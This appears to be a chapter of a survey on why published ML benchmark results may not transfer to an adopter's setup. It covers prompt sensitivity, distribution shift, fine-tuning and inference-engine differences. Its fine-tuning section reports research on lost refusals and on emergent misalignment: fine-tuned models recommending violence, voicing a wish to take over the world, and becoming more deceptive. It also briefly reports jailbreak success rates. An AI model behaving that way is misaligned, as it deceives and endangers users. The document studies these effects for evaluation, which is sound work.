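The experiment is easier to run on language models, because a researcher can change a prompt's format without changing the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered only details such as separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they kept the worked examples in the prompt the same, sampled ten plausible formats, and calculated the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

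The median spread between formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

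*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests look for an answer in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, as Sclar and colleagues did. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer was right. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points under the older scoring to 0.5 points under the model judge. Model rankings also became much more consistent. For mathematics, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model judge's.

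Averaging hides some of the remaining variation. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers and found that for 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. This variation can affect a user who asks a question once, even if overall accuracy hardly changes. The scoring problem can also affect adopters. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 outputs from four models and finds that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether software could extract the answer. If a hospital's program reads the model's output automatically, an answer it cannot extract is a failure, even if a human reader would understand it.

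Answers may also change because of random variation between runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests this by comparing repeated answers to one wording with answers to equivalent wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording the question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. For one Qwen model on a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for rewording and 6.6% for repeating.

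*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models with the same alterations to their prompts. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered prompts they checked still contained all the crucial information. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the original prompt to the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
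|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters lower the two commercial models' scores far less than the smallest Llama model's, but typos and spacing errors lower all five models' scores by similar amounts. The losses are somewhat larger than a typical user would see because they come from the worst alteration, picked after the fact. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the most damaging changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

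Models still often fail to follow exact instructions, and the wording affects how often. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of a fixed length in words, which a program can check without judging the content. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time when told to answer "using exactly" that many words, and 28.9% of the time when told to avoid any other number. The negative phrasing was only part of the cause. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. The wording also affected the models' ranking, with Claude Opus 4.8 first under the standard instruction and fifth under "Use no word count except N", where N is the number.

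Results on other tasks vary less when the prompt changes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of a system that writes database queries. Across five prompts, its agreement with human reviewers ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this stable because the confidence intervals overlap, but a test with 234 items could have missed a modest difference.

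Sensitivity to prompts has therefore shrunk, but unevenly. The largest swings from formatting occur mostly in older or smaller models and under rigid scoring. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but not immune. However, size alone is a poor predictor of sensitivity. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds no reliable relation between size and spread across prompts among ten models with one to eight billion parameters. Typos and strict instructions still measurably reduce the performance of much newer models.

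### Choosing a model by its published score

Every model scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the better models stayed ahead. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely. They trained over 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models that differed in architecture, training time or amount of training data usually fell near the same line.

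Miller and colleagues explain how such a line could arise with a simplified case. Two classes form round clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ and pushes them in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random push hardly ever lines up with the features a linear classifier uses. Its accuracies then satisfy, approximately,

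Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source has about 88% on the target, and one with 99% has about 95%. The better model stays better. The argument fails if the push is not random with respect to the model, as when a new hospital changes the very scanner signature that the model relies on.

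Miller and colleagues also report an exception, breast tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on slides from a new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the original score a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. For animal photographs, pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed different lines relating original accuracy to accuracy at new camera locations, so models with equal original scores could differ in accuracy at the new locations.

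In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which models with higher accuracy on the original test did worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this reversal. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which does little harm to its accuracy until those features change.

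A published score is thus a sensible way to discard clearly weak models when the new data resemble the old, but a poor way to choose among the leaders. Even on ImageNetV2, the model with the best original score came third, and the original fourth-place model came first. Teney and colleagues warn that selecting by the original test can miss the best model for the shifted data. Adopters should therefore include some models with slightly lower scores in their shortlist, preferably from developers who used different training data, and choose among them by testing on local cases.

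### What the experiments leave unknown about an adopter's data

Researchers who blur images or insert typos know exactly what they changed, but a model's robustness to such artificial changes may not extend to natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) finds that robustness to artificial image changes at most weakly predicts robustness to natural ones, so a model that tolerates added noise may still fail on photographs from a new camera.

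Natural shifts are more realistic, but researchers often select them because they lower performance. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if performance fell substantially. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including product reviews from other categories and years and street scenes from other locations. An adopter therefore cannot use WILDS to estimate how likely a drop is, and needs separate evidence about drops at real hospitals.

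An experiment of either kind estimates the error rate under a particular condition, e(x) in the notation of importance weighting, but not how often an adopter will meet that condition. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell 6.5 points when every prompt contained the most damaging kind of typing or spacing error. If one in ten of an adopter's prompts had such errors, and the effect were the same size, overall accuracy would fall by 0.65 points. For a group of users whose messages nearly always contain these errors, it could still fall by nearly the full 6.5 points.

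## Experiments that fine-tune the model

Unlike experiments that only change the inputs, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the developer's published results are for a different model from the one the adopter now has. Adopters usually test the fine-tuned model on held-out examples of their own task. This test can miss lower accuracy on data that differs from the fine-tuning data, biases inherited from the original training, weaker safety behaviour and, after some kinds of fine-tuning, harmful answers to questions unrelated to the task.

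### Feature distortion

Someone who adds a new output layer, or head, to a pretrained image model can train either that layer alone or all the weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two methods on ten distribution shifts. In one, the models were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

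| What the adopter trains | Average accuracy on the adopter's kind of data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All weights at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

An adopter choosing between the first two methods by a held-out test would pick the one that does worse on shifted data. That method does worse because its new output layer starts with random weights and makes large errors at first. Training reduces these errors by changing the output layer and the encoder together, which distorts the pretrained features. The features change mainly for inputs like the training examples, so the output layer ends up suited to the changed features and not to those of shifted data, which change less.

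A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1. The output layer multiplies the result by v, which should be 1 but starts at 2. In the adopter's examples x₂ is always 0, so training can change v and b₁ but not b₂. Training in very small steps keeps v² − b₁² constant at 3 and stops when v × b₁ = 1, at about v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55. The model now computes x₁ + 1.82x₂, which is correct on the adopter's data but 82% too high when x₁ is 0. Training the output layer first would have set v to 1, leaving no error to distort the encoder.

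In the experiments, too, training the output layer first changed the features much less than training all the weights at once. On one set of animal photographs, the change was about a seventeenth as large. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, training all the weights at once was less accurate than training the output layer alone (61.3% compared with 67.1%).

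The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles the original data, training all the weights did slightly better than training only the output layer (71.5% versus 69.7%). *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that the two-step remedy was also generally ineffective for vision transformers, a common type of image model, when there was little data. *FACT* (2026) still uses the idea, training the output layer alone in the first of its three phases. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) describes another approach, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights.

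### Inherited bias

Fine-tuning can also leave unwanted features in place when the adopter's data contain nothing that would change them. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by planting a bias they could track. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, then trained one model on the altered set and a comparison model on the original. They then fine-tuned both models for other tasks, using images without the square.

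To measure the bias, they added the yellow square to test images that a model had classified correctly and counted how many it then misclassified. Across a range of tasks, the models pretrained on altered images made more of these errors. An ordinary test for the new task would not have revealed the problem, because its images contain no yellow squares.

The bias was stronger when Salman and colleagues trained only the output layer than when they trained all the weights. They also added the square evenly across all classes in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted any label. This removed the bias when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained only the output layer. Freezing the encoder therefore preserves harmful features as well as protecting useful ones from distortion.

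Naturally occurring biases also persisted. One model learned to judge age from photographs in which older men and younger women were overrepresented. Salman and colleagues retrained its output layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women, but it still tended to label men "old" and women "young". In another test, they fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet model, which associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls, on ten categories that did not include tennis balls. Adding a yellow circle to the images still skewed its answers, but did not skew those of a model trained from scratch on the same ten categories.

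Language models can also keep biases from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tunes different pretrained models on different instruction data and finds that models with the same pretraining have more similar cognitive biases than models with the same instruction data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tests Olmo 3 after four successive training stages and finds some bias after pretraining and more after each later stage. Bias can also persist when a model is adapted by prompting alone. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, reports a correlation of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after such adaptation on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

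However, a pretrained model's bias score may not predict the bias of the adapted model. *From Global to Local* (2025) studies many versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and finds no dependable relation between their bias rankings before and after adaptation. Salman and colleagues' experiments establish that a particular bias can survive adaptation, but not how to choose the least biased starting model, so the adapted model needs its own test.

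### Accidental loss of safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions and answers, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after. With Alpaca, the share of answers in the most harmful category rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

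A fine-tuned model can perform normally on its intended task even after becoming less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning a small Llama 3.2 model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on a medical exam benchmark barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A mild direct correction to the weights raised the refusal rate to 72.0% with little further effect on the medical score. In a separate run, the same kind of correction at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

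The content of the new data seems to affect safety more than the mechanics of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, and each dataset made both models substantially more harmful. Training one of the models on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights, which may explain why refusals are so easy to disturb.

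Newer experiments show that fine-tuning can either raise or lower a model's rate of harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers and selected the most accurate version of each, as an adopter might. After training on school mathematics, Qwen3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. Averaged over training settings, the Llama model's final rate was lower than the original model's on one set of harmful requests and higher on another.

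Qwen3 4B's measured rate of harmful answers jumped to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions, partly because of a measurement error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained this way often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and that the automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Fine-tuning methods designed to preserve safety can reduce a model's harmful rate, but the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the settings. For the Llama model trained on mathematics, a method called SafeLoRA cut the harmful rate from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest setting lowered the harmful rate to 2.5%, but accuracy dropped to 49.7%.

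Adopters can also inherit the problem by downloading a model that someone else has fine-tuned. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares released medical models with their general-purpose base models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on model size.

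### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Some answers recommended violence or expressed a wish to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not show this change. In principle, a company could cause emergent misalignment by accident, for instance by fine-tuning a model on old code full of security flaws.

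The effect is real but less widespread than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions selected after the fact, while 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, though that training overlaps with test questions about harm and safety.

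Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If r is the share of answers showing a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, then

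shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% would therefore give a shift of 0.5. The table shows five of the models, with shifts averaged over the datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models changed least overall, but Gemma 4 still became considerably more deceptive. Qwen3.8's result may reflect the fine-tuning method, because the adapter did not modify part of the model's unusual architecture. Some of Ministral 3's shift may reflect a general loss of capability, since its scores on ordinary capability tests fell by 6.7 points. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much it changed, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well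 below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code. Neither study tested a current commercial model.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and narrow training on bad examples strengthens a harmful one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds that such training amplifies internal features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play and suppresses those linked to refusal and empathy. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads (components that relate words to one another) were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on individual questions from internal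 activity recorded before the narrow training.

These findings suggest that the original model partly determines what goes wrong, but they don't rule out other causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but traced most of this apparent recovery to differences in the length of the training answers.

Stopping training early can help with misalignment, unlike with feature distortion. In five of the seven training runs in which insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they could not access, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Early stopping worked less well for medical advice, because misalignment appeared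 before the models had learned most of the task.

Other remedies may only hide misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only with certain prompts, including harmless ones.

### Comparing the model before and after

An adopter needs a different comparison for each failure.

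| Failure that a test on the new task can miss | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Feature distortion | The fully fine-tuned model and one with only its output layer trained, on data from another place or time |
| Inherited bias | The fine-tuned model's answers to the same inputs with and without the suspected feature |
| Loss of safety behaviour | The original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same harmful requests |
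| Emergent misalignment | The original and fine-tuned models' answers to questions unrelated to the training data |

Testing for inherited bias requires paired inputs, because the original model has the same bias and comparing the two models may show no change. For the safety comparisons, the adopter should keep a copy of the original weights and run both models with the same prompts, software and settings. In a test of 200 harmful requests, the clinical assistant's fall in refusals from 87.0% to 57.5% would mean 59 fewer refusals, far more than chance would explain.

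Domingues and colleagues add a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with good answers. If the control changes as much as the adopter's model, the bad answers in the training data are probably not the cause. The researchers also track ordinary capability, coherence and refusals, which helps distinguish harmful behaviour from broken output. The tests also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

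The prompts should cover the formats and standing instructions that users will encounter, because some misalignment appears only in particular contexts. Changing only the random seed moved the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 73% to 82% in Fraser and colleagues' most variable case, so an adopter who repeats the fine-tuning needs to repeat the comparison.

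## Comparisons of the same weights run by different software

An adopter who uses a model's weights unchanged can still get results that differ from the developer's, because the inference engine, its settings and its numerical precision all affect the output. Researchers measure these effects by running the same weights on the same inputs in several programs. This is harder with hosted endpoints, where an outsider sees only the answers. In both cases, showing that outputs differ is much easier than showing that one set is worse.

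### Models that share a name

An early comparison covered models with the same name but not necessarily the same weights. In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022) examined 36 image architectures in four collections: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision and Keras Applications. They used the ImageNet accuracies the collections reported, without rerunning the tests, and counted the arithmetic operations each model needs to process an image.

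Accuracy differed between the collections by more than 0.96 percentage points for 12 of the 35 architectures with reported accuracies, and the largest gap was 2.62 points. ResNet V1 152 was 78.31% accurate in Torchvision but 76.6% accurate in Keras, which was worse than Torchvision's smaller ResNet V1 101, at 77.37%. Randomness in training may have contributed to these gaps. Montes and colleagues cite research in which this randomness alone changed accuracy by up to 10.8 points, although D'Amour and colleagues found far less variation on the ordinary ImageNet test.

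The amount of computation differed between collections by more than 10% for eight architectures. Torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many operations as ONNX's, because the ONNX model labeled 1.0 was actually the more efficient version 1.1. Switching from 1.0 to 1.1 within the ONNX collection would therefore not have reduced computation. TensorFlow's ResNet V2 models needed over 85% more operations than the versions elsewhere that needed the fewest, mainly because they took images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of the original paper's 224 by 224.

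Departing from the paper did not always make a model worse. The Keras version of ResNet V2 50 has extra pooling connections and takes larger steps across the image in some layers. It needed 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion for the ONNX version, which is more faithful to the paper, and its reported accuracy was slightly higher (76% versus 75.81%).

### Five engines and one reference

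In later work that held the weights fixed, *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open language models in five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Every program used 16-bit weights on the same type of GPU and handled one request at a time. The researchers applied the chat template themselves, so that each engine received the same text, and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

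The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the six programs, in percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA Verified contains short factual questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
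| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The largest gap was for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, which scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Many of the other gaps involve only a few questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a gap of 3.5 points is seven questions. Each gap is also between the best and worst of six programs, so it is larger than the difference between a typical pair.

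Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the changes. The DeepSeek model gave different final answers in Ollama and Transformers to 27.4% of the GSM8K questions, or about 361 of 1,319. It got 219 fewer questions right in Ollama. The other 142 disagreements were either between two wrong answers or gains and losses that cancelled out. On GPQA Diamond, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in Transformers.

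The gap also appeared on another type of GPU, where the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores differed by 17.2 points between engines. It was about as large when the model sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities instead of using greedy decoding.

Pape and colleagues also tested safety with JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The attacks' success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently. A success rate measured in one engine may therefore be wrong for another.

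In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models ranked in the same order as in Transformers. The exception was GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B scored higher than the DeepSeek model in Transformers, with 71 correct answers to 66, but lower in LMDeploy, with 70 to 71. The five models differed widely in ability, so reversals are probably more common among models that are closer in ability.

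No engine was best for every model. Transformers, the reference program, had the best average rank but was the sole leader in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and test. It was also slow, producing about 12 tokens a second with Qwen3 30B, compared with 137 for SGLang. Adopters with many users therefore have a strong reason to use a different engine.

### Hidden defaults

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to each prompt, even when an option that should have left prompts unchanged was on. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This can harm mathematical reasoning, where a model often has to repeat numbers from earlier steps.

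The researchers corrected these settings one at a time and ran GSM8K again.

| Model and engine | Default settings | Extra marker removed | Repetition penalty off | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama | 74.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek model in Ollama | 61.9% | 69.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek model in LMDeploy | 73.5% | 78.2% | Not applicable | 78.5% |

For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, the two separate gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the original gap of 16.6, so their effects probably overlap. The marker problem did not affect Qwen3 4B because its template doesn't use a start marker, and turning off the penalty did not change its accuracy.

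These are installation failures, since correcting a setting recovered much of the lost accuracy. An adopter can look for them by printing the exact tokens that reach the model and listing every decoding setting, including defaults. Comparing only the prompt text can miss the problem, because an engine may add the marker after it receives the text.

### How rounding changes an answer

Engines with the same settings can still produce different outputs, because computers round numbers and different programs add them in different orders. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how these small rounding differences can change a whole answer.

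1. The computer rounds each intermediate result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The same three numbers therefore have two different totals. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total in this example.
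2. The order of addition depends on the system. A GPU splits long sums into parts and works on them at the same time. The way it splits them can depend on the type of GPU, the engine's code and the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.
3. The differences build up as the calculation passes through the model's layers, and slightly change the probabilities of the next token. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another system configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.
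4. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, so the first run continues with "know" and the second with "have".
5. The model uses everything it has written so far to choose the next token. From this point on, the two runs have different inputs, and they may follow different reasoning to different conclusions.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using vLLM and greedy decoding throughout. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 combinations in BF16. The standard deviation fell to 5.7 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, and to zero in 32-bit precision.

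AIME's small size exaggerates the effect on scores, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 point. But over 90% of the model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied less on AIME, with standard deviations below two points.

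Even with the temperature set to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, one installation can give different outputs for identical requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different outputs.

Full 32-bit precision makes outputs much more repeatable, but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision. Another remedy is to keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the version of this method from He and Thinking Machines Lab slows matrix multiplication by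 about 20% and works only within one type of GPU. The paper extends the method so that different GPU types also produce identical results.

Rounding does not seem to push accuracy consistently up or down. Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations for text shared by several prompts. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by 3.5 points in Ollama but fell by 0.5 in llama.cpp. They also changed how LMDeploy chooses between tokens with equal scores. It had been choosing arbitrarily, and making it follow the reference program's rule lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.5 points. In other tests, these changes often made little or no difference to the score, but some individual answers still changed.

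An adopter can estimate the size of this variation by repeating a test with different batch sizes. When the model samples tokens at random, averaging more runs reduces the variation. Across six configurations, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's average accuracy in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 runs per AIME problem and 0.4 points with 64.

### What papers record about their software

To reproduce a published score, an adopter needs to know which engine the researchers used. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They classified the papers with a language model, checked samples by hand, and found 9,018 whose researchers had run open language models.

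About a quarter of these 9,018 papers, 2,257, gave no link to code or a project page. Of those, 820 (36%) named the engine in the text. The other 1,437, or 16% of the total, gave neither the engine's name nor any code from which a reader might identify it. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026, so there were many possibilities.

Of 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, 460 were missing or contained no code, and another 1,778 had code but no list of the software it required. The remaining 3,860 had such a list, though it might omit version numbers. The researchers could confirm a software list for 43% of the papers. For many of the others, an adopter who gets a lower score has no documented setup to compare with, so cannot easily tell whether the installation or the original claim is at fault.

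### Comparing an endpoint with the original weights

The provider of a hosted endpoint chooses the engine, precision and settings, and may not disclose them. Providers serving the same open model can differ a lot, as Moonshot AI found with vendors of its Kimi K2 model. The simplest check is to send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a local copy of the weights, both with greedy decoding. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with two models, 100 prompts and several providers, and the outputs never matched exactly. Rounding alone can cause a mismatch, so it is more useful to test whether the endpoint's answers differ from the local copy's by more than chance would explain.

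Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. One set contains answers from the original weights and the other contains answers from the endpoint, with tokens chosen at random in both cases. If the endpoint is faithful, answers should resemble each other as much between the two sets as within each set. The test measures this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

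MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here E means the average, p and p′ are different answers from the reference, q and q′ are different answers from the endpoint, and k is the similarity of two answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that k worked best when it simply counted the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference returns "the patient is stable" and "the patient is improving", while the endpoint returns "this patient seems stable" and "this patient seems well". The two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs of one reference and one endpoint answer match in two, one, one and one positions, an average of 1.25. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.25 = 3.5.

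A permutation test shows whether 3.5 is large. It shuffles the answers, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. If the source of an answer makes no difference, the MMD of the original split should be typical of the other splits. The four answers here can form two pairs in three ways, with MMDs of 3.5, −1 and −2.5. (A negative value can occur in a small sample and means that answers are more similar between groups than within them.) The original split has the highest MMD, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference.

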